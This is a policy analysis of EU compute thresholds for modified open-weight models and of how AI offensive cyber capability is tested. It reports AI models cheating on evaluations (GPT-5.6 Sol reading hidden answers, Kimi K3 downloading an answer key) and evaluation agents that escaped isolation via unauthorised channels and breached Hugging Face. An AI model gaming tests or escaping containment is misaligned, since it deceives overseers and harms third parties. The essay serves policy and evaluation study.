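Accounts differ on how much compute this took. Particle reports that Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, attributed about a quarter of the final model's training compute to Kimi K2.5 and the rest to Cursor. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) applies that figure only to pre-training. By Particle's account, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot, which is nine times the one-third limit. By The Decoder's account, Cursor's share would be even higher, because the compute it used for reinforcement learning would be added to its three-quarters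 of pre-training.

Composer 2.5, a later model, starts from the same version of Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that 85 percent of the model's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. That makes Cursor's share 5.7 times the original compute, or 17 times the limit. Cursor may have counted some work that the Commission would exclude, such as tests or abandoned experiments. But Composer 2.5 would fall below the limit only if the Commission excluded more than nine tenths of Cursor's compute.

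These ratios don't give a total in FLOP. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on more than about 7.8 trillion tokens, Kimi K2.5's training compute exceeded 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and Composer 2.5's total exceeded 10^25. This is likely, since even among the small language models the Commission uses as examples, five of the six with known token counts were trained on 10 trillion or more.

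The total matters because the Commission expects a provider to count the compute behind any existing weights it builds on. Anysphere would probably have to notify the Commission about Composer 2.5, then, even if Kimi K2.5 has no systemic risk. Anysphere might argue that a model specialised in programming is not general-purpose, although the Commission counts code as text. Cursor is much further from California's threshold. Its own compute would exceed 10^26 only if Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5 on about 92 trillion tokens.

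The two Composer models also give some evidence of what heavy modification adds. Cursor reports that scores rose from 61.7 to 69.3 percent between the two models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Both models came from the same weights, so Moonshot's training cannot explain the difference. In OpenAI's cyber tests, gpt-oss mainly lacked the same kind of skill, using tools and carrying out long tasks.

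### Small changes that raise a specific danger

Composer is unusual. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach the one-third limit at present and calls the rule mainly forward-looking. The changes that worry security researchers can be far smaller. Wei and colleagues, for example, used eight chip-hours to substantially improve an open model's results on hacking puzzles.

Such a change might be significant by the European Commission's general test, since the one-third compute threshold is only an indication. A modifier who made a systemic-risk model much better at finding software flaws would have changed its capabilities and its risk, regardless of how much compute they used. But the Commission's published answers state the rule more rigidly, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than one third. A reader of those answers would reasonably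 conclude that a modification that uses little compute creates no duties.

Modifications by different people can also add up. Suppose three companies work on a model in turn, and each adds 30 percent of the original compute before publishing the result. Together they add 90 percent, but if each compares its own training with the original model, none exceeds one third. A similar problem affects models just below the systemic-risk threshold. If a model took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 10^24, the total exceeds 10^25, but the modifier has added only about 11 percent and so is not a provider.

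The draft guidelines would have covered that last case by adding the two amounts. The industry submission objected that a small company could then take on the heaviest duties by making a trivial change, or could skip a safety improvement to stay below the threshold. Both objections are fair, and the final guidelines do not include the rule in that form.

The case against a lower limit is stronger still. To include eight chip-hours of training, the limit would have to fall to about 10^19 FLOP, which would also cover someone who teaches a model to answer customers' emails. Thousands of harmless modifiers would have to document their work, and those who started from a systemic-risk model would have to evaluate it and notify the Commission. A lower limit also wouldn't reach an attacker who modifies a model privately, because that person places nothing on the market. These are good reasons not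 to lower the compute figure, but they are weaker against a rule that names particular changes, such as deliberately removing safeguards and publishing the result.

Defenders of the present rule can add that the original developer is already responsible for small modifications. The developer of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, including foreseeable misuse of modified copies. The Commission's reasoning for the one-third limit depends on this duty. It argues that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk, which implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller ones.

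How predictable a modification is depends more on its kind than on the compute it uses. Any developer can foresee that people will remove a model's refusals, but it is much harder to foresee what someone will achieve by modifying the model with a private collection of software flaws. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no method a developer could use to calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that anyone would develop one soon.

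The Commission's Code of Practice describes the developer's duty in more detail. Providers can voluntarily follow its measures to show that they comply with the Act, and those who don't sign must show compliance in another way. Under the Code's safety chapter, developers of systemic-risk models should test them with techniques at least as good as those that likely attackers would use, including fine-tuning. They should also use safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model.

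For an open-weight developer, the testing requirement is demanding but achievable, since OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss. The safeguard requirement is much harder to meet, because known defences either can be undone by modest further training or work mainly for narrow biological knowledge. If a developer finds that cheap fine-tuning would make its model seriously dangerous, withholding the weights may be its only adequate safeguard.

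The Code answers part of the objection, because a developer who follows it should discover many dangerous modifications before release, while there is still time to act. But these duties apply only to models with systemic risk. If a model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the Commission has not designated it, the Act does not require its developer to test what fine-tuning could add, or someone who fine-tunes it for $500 to test the result.

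### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring what a modification does to a model instead of how much compute it took. They discuss two ways to compare the modified model with the original. The comparison detects change whether or not the model has become dangerous.

The method they prefer rates both models in four broad areas of cognitive ability. It then adds up the differences, regardless of direction:

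distance = |A₁ − B₁| + |A₂ − B₂| + |A₃ − B₃| + |A₄ − B₄|

Here A₁ to A₄ are the original model's ratings and B₁ to B₄ are the modified model's. If the distance exceeds a chosen limit, the regulator could treat the modified model as new. The researchers like this measure because successive changes in the same direction add up, which would help when several parties modify a model in turn, if they all used the original model as the baseline.

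The measure is poorly suited to finding a specific danger because it can count a small improvement in every area as a bigger change than a large improvement in one. If the original model scores 3 in all four areas, raising every score to 3.3 produces a distance of 1.2, while raising a single score to 4 produces a distance of only 1. Skill at exploiting software flaws is also much narrower than any of the four areas, so a large improvement in it might hardly affect the ratings. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this limitation. They designed the measure for general-purpose models and recommend it only if regulators don't want to treat a model as new merely because it has improved at a few tasks.

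The other method compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the observed agreement is 0.8 and the expected agreement is 0.5, the similarity is 0.6. A score of 1 means the models always choose the same answers with complete confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. A regulator could choose questions about cybersecurity to detect a narrow change that the broad ratings would miss. But the measure shows only that the answers differ, so a model that has lost cybersecurity knowledge could score the same as one that has gained it. Multiple-choice questions also reveal little about whether a model can carry out an attack.

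Neither method, as proposed, would reliably detect when a model's refusals have been removed, which changes its willingness to help more than its abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that later work could add a profile of a model's tendencies. They exclude scaffolds and better prompts because these don't change the model itself.

The study does not assign the testing to anyone or set a limit, which the researchers consider a policy decision. If modifiers had to run the tests, even those making harmless changes would have to do so before they knew whether they had any other duties. The researchers therefore suggest looking for indicators that take less work to measure, such as compute, cost or the amount of data. Regulators could apply common modification methods to several models in varying amounts, measure the change in behaviour, and set a limit only if an indicator predicts it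 well. The researchers warn that the same compute can have different effects depending on the method, and that adding a skill is much harder than removing one. The Commission bases its one-third figure on an expectation that modifications of that size will be significant, and offers no experiments of this kind to support it.

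## How offensive cyber capability is measured

A regulator needs reliable tests to judge a model by its abilities instead of its training compute. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls cybersecurity a quite mature field of testing but warns that a fixed set of tests can miss unforeseen dangers. Evaluators mainly use security puzzles, known software flaws, simulated networks and experiments with human participants, listed here roughly from least to most like a real attack.

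### Security puzzles

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model receives tools and a small, self-contained system with a planted weakness, which it must exploit to find hidden text. A computer can check whether the model has found the text, so scoring requires no human judgement. A model that almost finds it scores zero, the same as one that made no attempt.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sorts its cybersecurity puzzles by difficulty. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's restricted-access model Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time.

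Each puzzle tests a few skills in isolation, while a real attack can take dozens of steps across several machines. *CyScenarioBench*, a test by the AI security company Irregular, uses whole scenarios for this reason. Irregular finds that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to order the tasks or recover from their own errors. These failures suggest that single-task tests overestimate the risk, since a model that solves every puzzle may still be unable to carry out a whole attack. Irregular, however, concludes that such tests underestimate the risk.

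Many puzzle sets are also small. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) reports that Cybench, which OpenAI also used in its gpt-oss study, has 40 puzzles. If a model has an even chance of solving each one, luck can easily move its score by 15 percentage points in either direction. With the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym's own test, the margin is about 2.5 points.

### Reproducing known software flaws

CyberGym tests models on flaws that people have already found and repaired in 188 real software projects, rather than on invented puzzles. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs and records which ones cause a crash. In the main version of the test, the model gets a short description of a flaw and the program's source code from before the repair. It must write an input that triggers the flaw, and it can test inputs on a working copy of the program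 and use the errors to revise them.

The scoring program runs the input on the versions of the software from before and after the repair. The model passes if the input crashes only the unrepaired version. Both versions contain sanitizers, which are built-in checks that stop the program when it mishandles memory.

Wang and colleagues vary the difficulty by changing what the model receives:

- At level 0, it gets only the unrepaired code and must look for a flaw without help.
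- At level 1, the main version, it also gets the description.
- Level 2 adds a record of where in the code the crash occurred.
- Level 3 adds the repair and the repaired code. An attacker is in this position when a company has published a security update that many of its customers have not yet installed.

Human experts take about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. In 2025, the best models that Wang and colleagues tested passed only about 20 percent of such tasks. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 7.7 to 22 percent, so the same model could look weak or strong depending on how much compute it used at inference.

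CyberGym tests only part of an attack, even when a model scores highly. It contains only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, and the model needs only to cause a crash. An attacker usually wants to read data or take control of a machine, which takes further work. At level 1, the model is also given a description of the flaw, so it does not have to search for one. A successor test, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), has 920 tasks in which the model must find a flaw, trigger it and then write a repair, so it measures defensive skill as well.

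The pass rule can also credit a model for triggering the wrong flaw. The two versions of a program may differ by several repairs, and an input that triggers any of the repaired flaws will pass. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) compared the materials for each of the 1,507 tasks with the crash that OSS-Fuzz originally recorded, and found inconsistencies in 338 tasks (22.4 percent). In 110 of these, the description and the repair both pointed to a different flaw from the one that caused the recorded crash.

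They then examined a complete run by the open-weight model GLM-5.3, which passed 1,286 tasks, or 85.3 percent. In 89 of those passes, the model had triggered some other flaw, and in 10 the evidence was insufficient. Excluding these 99 passes lowers the score to 78.8 percent.

A language model made most of these judgements, and Ding and Wu say their verdicts on the passes need independent validation. Errors in the test can also lower a score. In 217 tasks, Ding and Wu judged that the supposedly repaired version still contained at least part of the original flaw, so a correct input might crash both versions and count as a failure.

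The stricter score is better for measuring whether a model can reproduce a particular flaw on request, but less suitable for measuring how dangerous the model is. In one task, GLM-5.3 was supposed to trigger a flaw in HarfBuzz, a library that programs use to display text, but it triggered a different one elsewhere in the library. The strict rule counts this as a failure, although the flaw was real and might have been just as useful to an attacker.

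### Simulated networks

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine many skills in one operation. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. The model receives access to the network, an instruction to attack it and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI records how many steps the model completes and whether it reaches the end.

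Mythos Preview was the first model to reach the end, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published a month later, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

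Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. At the 95 percent confidence level, three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent, and six successes with a rate from about 26 to 88 percent. The increase from three to six could therefore be luck, although the results on Cooling Tower make it more likely that the newer version really was stronger.

Counting steps gets more information from each attempt, but a model that gets stuck on one step isn't tested on the later ones. AISI designed Cooling Tower to test attacks on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary computers, so its failure provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

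AISI's ranges are easier to attack than real networks. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. No defenders are watching, the usual defensive tools are missing, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has access, but it cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

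Failure on a range can be more informative than success. Wallace and colleagues expected a security professional to solve all five ranges they used for gpt-oss. They took poor performance as a strong sign that a model lacked skills needed for autonomous attacks, but did not treat good performance as proof that it had reached OpenAI's "High" level of cyber capability. Failure supports that conclusion only if the evaluators gave the model a fair chance to succeed.

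### Studies with human participants

The tests described so far measure what a model can do alone. An uplift study measures how much better people perform with a model's help than without it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes an uplift study that AISI commissioned from the American research institute RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three chains of security challenges. RAND randomly assigned about half of them to use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest to work without AI.

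Most of the measured benefits of AI access were too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with a technical background. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, which suggests that AI helped them more with starting than with finishing. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

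The models may have helped even though the result was not statistically significant. With about 78 people in each group, and half of them succeeding, a difference would have to reach about 16 percentage points to be significant. Comparisons within a single skill level involve fewer people, so they need a larger difference. The study can rule out a very large benefit from chatbots in 2025 on these challenges, but not a moderate one.

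The result was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's software that lets a model carry out tasks on a computer. Using models from the Claude 4.6 generation, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a process stopped responding.

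The repeat had no control group and no novices, so it was not another uplift study. But it shows that the earlier participants struggled partly because of how they used AI. They had to ask a chatbot for advice and act on it themselves, whereas the agent in the repeat ran the commands and corrected its own mistakes. An uplift study takes months, and by the time it ends, attackers may have better models and different ways to use them.

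### Counting repeated attempts

Evaluators often let a model try each task several times. They can report the average success rate per attempt or the share of tasks that the model solves at least once. These figures can differ greatly. If attempts are independent, a model with a 5 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the number of attempts.

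Real attempts are often not independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If the model had an even chance on each of the tasks with mixed results, six attempts would solve about 66 percent of all the tasks at least once. If it had an even chance on every task, they would solve about 98 percent. In both cases one attempt succeeds 50 percent of the time on average, so evaluators need results for individual tasks to know how much an attacker would gain by retrying.

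### How a time horizon is fitted

A score of 60 percent means little to someone who doesn't know the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed expressing ability as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. The paper estimated a 50 percent horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

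To find a horizon, METR first pays skilled people to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. If several succeed, it takes the geometric mean of their times, and if it has no usable times it relies on estimates. The model then attempts each task several times. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task. METR (2026) explains the calculation in a March post on its modelling assumptions, which amounts to:

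success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the length at which the model should succeed half the time. The number β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon follows from the same curve:

80 percent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of three hours if β were 1, but only about 70 minutes if β were 0.6. The 80 percent horizon is shorter because a model becomes unreliable on tasks much shorter than those it fails half the time. An attacker who can retry freely may care more about the 50 percent horizon, while one who must avoid mistakes needs a much higher success rate.

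Because of the shape of the curve, better results on easy tasks can lower a model's 50 percent horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy. When METR changed the model's data to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the curve fell more steeply, which also almost doubled the 80 percent horizon to over two hours.

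Human completion times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. None of its roughly 230 tasks is longer than 30 hours, and it considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable. The people timed were new to the task, so someone who already knew the system might finish a two-hour task faster.

A task's difficulty for a model also rises unevenly with the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming an even rise. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks taking 30 minutes. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases, and a steady doubling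 time can conceal such differences.

### AISI's cyber horizons

METR's tasks mostly concern software engineering, with some cybersecurity and machine learning. AISI calculates a separate time horizon from its own cyber tasks, which test skills such as finding weaknesses in websites and working out how a program works without seeing its source code. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. With 2.5 million tokens per task, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

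In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

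The estimate of 4.7 months doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving out any one of them gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, again for 80 percent reliability. The two organisations' different tasks therefore show similar rates of progress, which makes it less likely that either result comes from an unusual choice of tasks.

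The newest models' level of capability is much less certain than the direction of change. Only six of AISI's cyber tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every attempt. When a model hardly ever fails, evaluators have too few failures to estimate the limit of its ability.

### What makes a score too low or too high

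AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, though it allows 100 million on its ranges. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But newer models benefit more than older ones from a larger token budget, so results under the limit probably understate both what the newest models can do and how fast capability has grown. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving even at 100 million tokens.

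The scaffold can also limit a model's performance. AISI uses a simple one, again to allow comparison. METR first tries several scaffolds on a small group of practice tasks, fixes failures unrelated to ability, and then runs the model on a larger, separate group. This gives the model a better chance without fitting the scaffold to the test questions. A regulator comparing models from different years might prefer AISI's fixed setup, but one deciding whether a model is dangerous needs to know the best performance an evaluator can get from it.

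Refusals can make a capable model look harmless. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on long written biology questions until further training removed its refusals. In RAND's cybersecurity study, half of the participants with AI access had a request refused, and 40 percent of that group needed at least three more tries to get an answer. The developer of a closed model can give evaluators a version with fewer restrictions, as OpenAI did for METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators can remove the refusals themselves if the model is open-weight.

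Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. If a task and its answer were in the training data, the model may recall the answer instead of working it out. Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon falls by 40 percent, to about seven hours, when METR leaves out its publicly available tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. METR suspects that the model is simply good at the kind of optimisation problem in a few of the public tasks. If so, the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can change a horizon.

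The software flaws in CyberGym's test set are also public. In 2025, Wang and colleagues compared models' results on older and more recent flaws and found no strong effect from models having seen them before. That finding may not hold for later models, which may have trained on reports about any of the flaws, since the newest became public in April 2025. Answers can also leak during a test. RAND's researchers saw one model use the progress another had made on the same target, which saved time and money. Evaluators can prevent this by restoring the target to its original state before each run.

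Tests also become less useful as models improve. The best CyberGym score rose from about 20 percent in 2025 to at least 85 percent in GLM-5.3's run, and RAND's researchers think security puzzles may soon be too easy to distinguish the best models. AISI expects the same of ranges without defences and is building new ones with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. RAND warns that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results will depend on how skilled the defenders are. But a perfect score on a test without defenders can only establish a minimum level of ability.

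### METR's three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

More tasks or tokens won't solve the problem of cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

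METR calculated the 50 percent horizon in three ways from the same runs.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and each rule for scoring the cheating attempts has a weakness. If METR counts them as failures, it assumes that the model could not have solved the tasks honestly. If it discards them, it has no data left for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. If it counts them as successes, it credits the model with work the model did not do. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. Its judgment that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models was based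 instead on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

The usual reason for counting cheating as failure is weaker in a cyber test, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has used an offensive skill, even though it has not completed the assigned task. The evaluator can still score the attempt as a failure and report the break-in separately as evidence of capability. A regulator who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would miss that evidence.

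METR also tested the model under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It also says that the task's wording and the scaffold's instructions may affect how often a model cheats. Two honest evaluators using the same rule could therefore detect different amounts of cheating in the same model and calculate different horizons.

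### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, models in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards and had tried to isolate them from the internet. Before the break-in, the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and gained internet access.

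Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI earlier, on 27 June, to suspicious activity by agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. The agents later also reached a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and a user's account on another service.

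OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and brought in outside investigators, including METR. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR found about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board while trying to work out how to get past a common hacking test.

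The breach provided evidence of offensive ability against a real company, which a cyber range without defenders cannot do. But it was poor evidence for a score, because nobody had set a task, fixed the number of attempts or measured how long people would need for the same work. The agents also shared what they had learned, so an evaluator could not treat their attempts as independent or use their success rate in the formula for repeated attempts.

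The incident also showed that accurate testing can conflict with safety. A model performs best with fewer refusals, better tools and more time, but these also make an escape more likely and more harmful. Strict isolation lowers that risk but can lead evaluators to underestimate the model's ability, because a real attacker could let it search the web for published flaws and download software. Evaluators can put copies of useful websites and tools inside the isolated network, but they have to guess what an attacker's model would look for.

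## What cyber tests find in open-weight models, set against their training compute

If compute thresholds work for open-weight models, the models best at attacking computer systems should be above the thresholds and the weaker ones below. British and American government institutes tested several open-weight models in 2026, so there is good evidence about their offensive skill. Their training compute is harder to establish, and outsiders often have to estimate it.

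### How far open models trail closed ones

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measures how far two open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The models are DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. For each, AISI looked for an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

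AISI first tested the models on 70 of its short cyber tasks. Someone with a technical background could usually solve the 18 easiest, while the 8 hardest require at least ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, five months older. When AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with twenty times as many tokens, each open model still did about as well as the same closed models.

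The open models did worse on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had never been among the best models for cyber tasks. AISI gives these results less weight because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. A stall is also hard to interpret, since the model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may be bad at sticking to a long plan.

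AISI concludes that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so the study provides no evidence about help with biological weapons, for example.

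*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used different tests and found a similar lag. In cyber capability, it rated the model equal to Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In overall capability, it rated the model equal to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, so the general lag was longer than the cyber lag. Another estimate of the general lag, about four months, would narrow that difference, but its attribution to Epoch AI is unconfirmed.

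CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months across cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On a set of 285 difficult security puzzles, CAISI estimated from a sample that V4 Pro would solve 32 percent. Opus 4.6 solved 46 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent. GLM-5.2 later solved 39 percent.

### What a lag in months means

The same lag can hide a small or a large difference in ability, depending on how fast the best models are improving. If the length of task they can complete doubles at a steady rate, the open models' task length as a share of the closed models' is:

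share = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

AISI estimates that the length of tasks models can reliably complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, an open model four months behind the best closed model could complete tasks 55 percent as long, and one seven months behind, 36 percent as long. If the best closed model could reliably complete tasks that take an expert ten hours, the best open model could complete tasks that take roughly three and a half to five and a half hours.

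The same doubling time of 4.7 months gives a share of 23 to 41 percent for the longer lag of 2025, so the open models have gained ground. With AISI's earlier estimate of eight months, the 2025 share would have been 42 to 59 percent, and the open models would have gained no ground. The first comparison has better support because AISI based the 4.7-month estimate on models released since late 2024.

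The calculation assumes the closed models stayed on their trend, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded it in April 2026. The open models' share in June was therefore probably below 36 to 55 percent. AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will make a similar jump.

CAISI's ratings show how much difference a lag can make. CAISI rates models and tasks on one scale, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 came out in the same month, but V4 Pro scored 800 overall and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

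Open models make up for some of this by being cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one 100-million-token attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if V4 Pro fails at random, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

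### Kimi K3

The joint AISI and CAISI assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 also included ExploitBench, a test that Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the fix for the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. There are 16 achievements, ranging from causing a crash to running any code the model chooses, and the score is the share of them that the model reaches across the flaws.

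Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap was widest for the most dangerous result, running code of the model's own choosing in the browser, which may let an attacker take over the computer rather than just crash the browser. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

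On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It matched Opus 4.6, a closed model about five months older, which had averaged 16. Kimi K3 completed the full attack once, but four publicly released closed models had already done so, the best of them in seven out of ten attempts.

These results are preliminary. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and their overall rating of its cyber capability comes from ExploitBench alone.

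The Next Web (2026) reports that in a separate test, the company Frontier Security used AISI's benchmark software to test Kimi K3's defensive skills and left outbound internet access open by mistake. Kimi K3 found the connection, downloaded the answer key from the software site GitHub and read it. The model did not have to break through any barrier, so the episode is better evidence that it cheats than that it is good at hacking.

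### GLM-5.3

The most useful comparison for a compute threshold is between GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen safeguards.

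In the model card *GLM-5.3* (Z.ai, 2026), the company states that both models use the same base model and that every gain came from post-training, the stages after the main pre-training run. It adds that cyber capability developed faster than it had expected. Its own results show much larger gains in exploiting flaws than in reproducing them:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
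| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on V8) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% |
| ExploitGym (869 tasks, six-hour limit) | 39 solved | 130 solved | 70 solved |

Developers' own figures may overstate their models' capability. DeepSeek's results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as models released two months earlier, but CAISI's tests placed it eight months behind. Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that could not have been in its training data.

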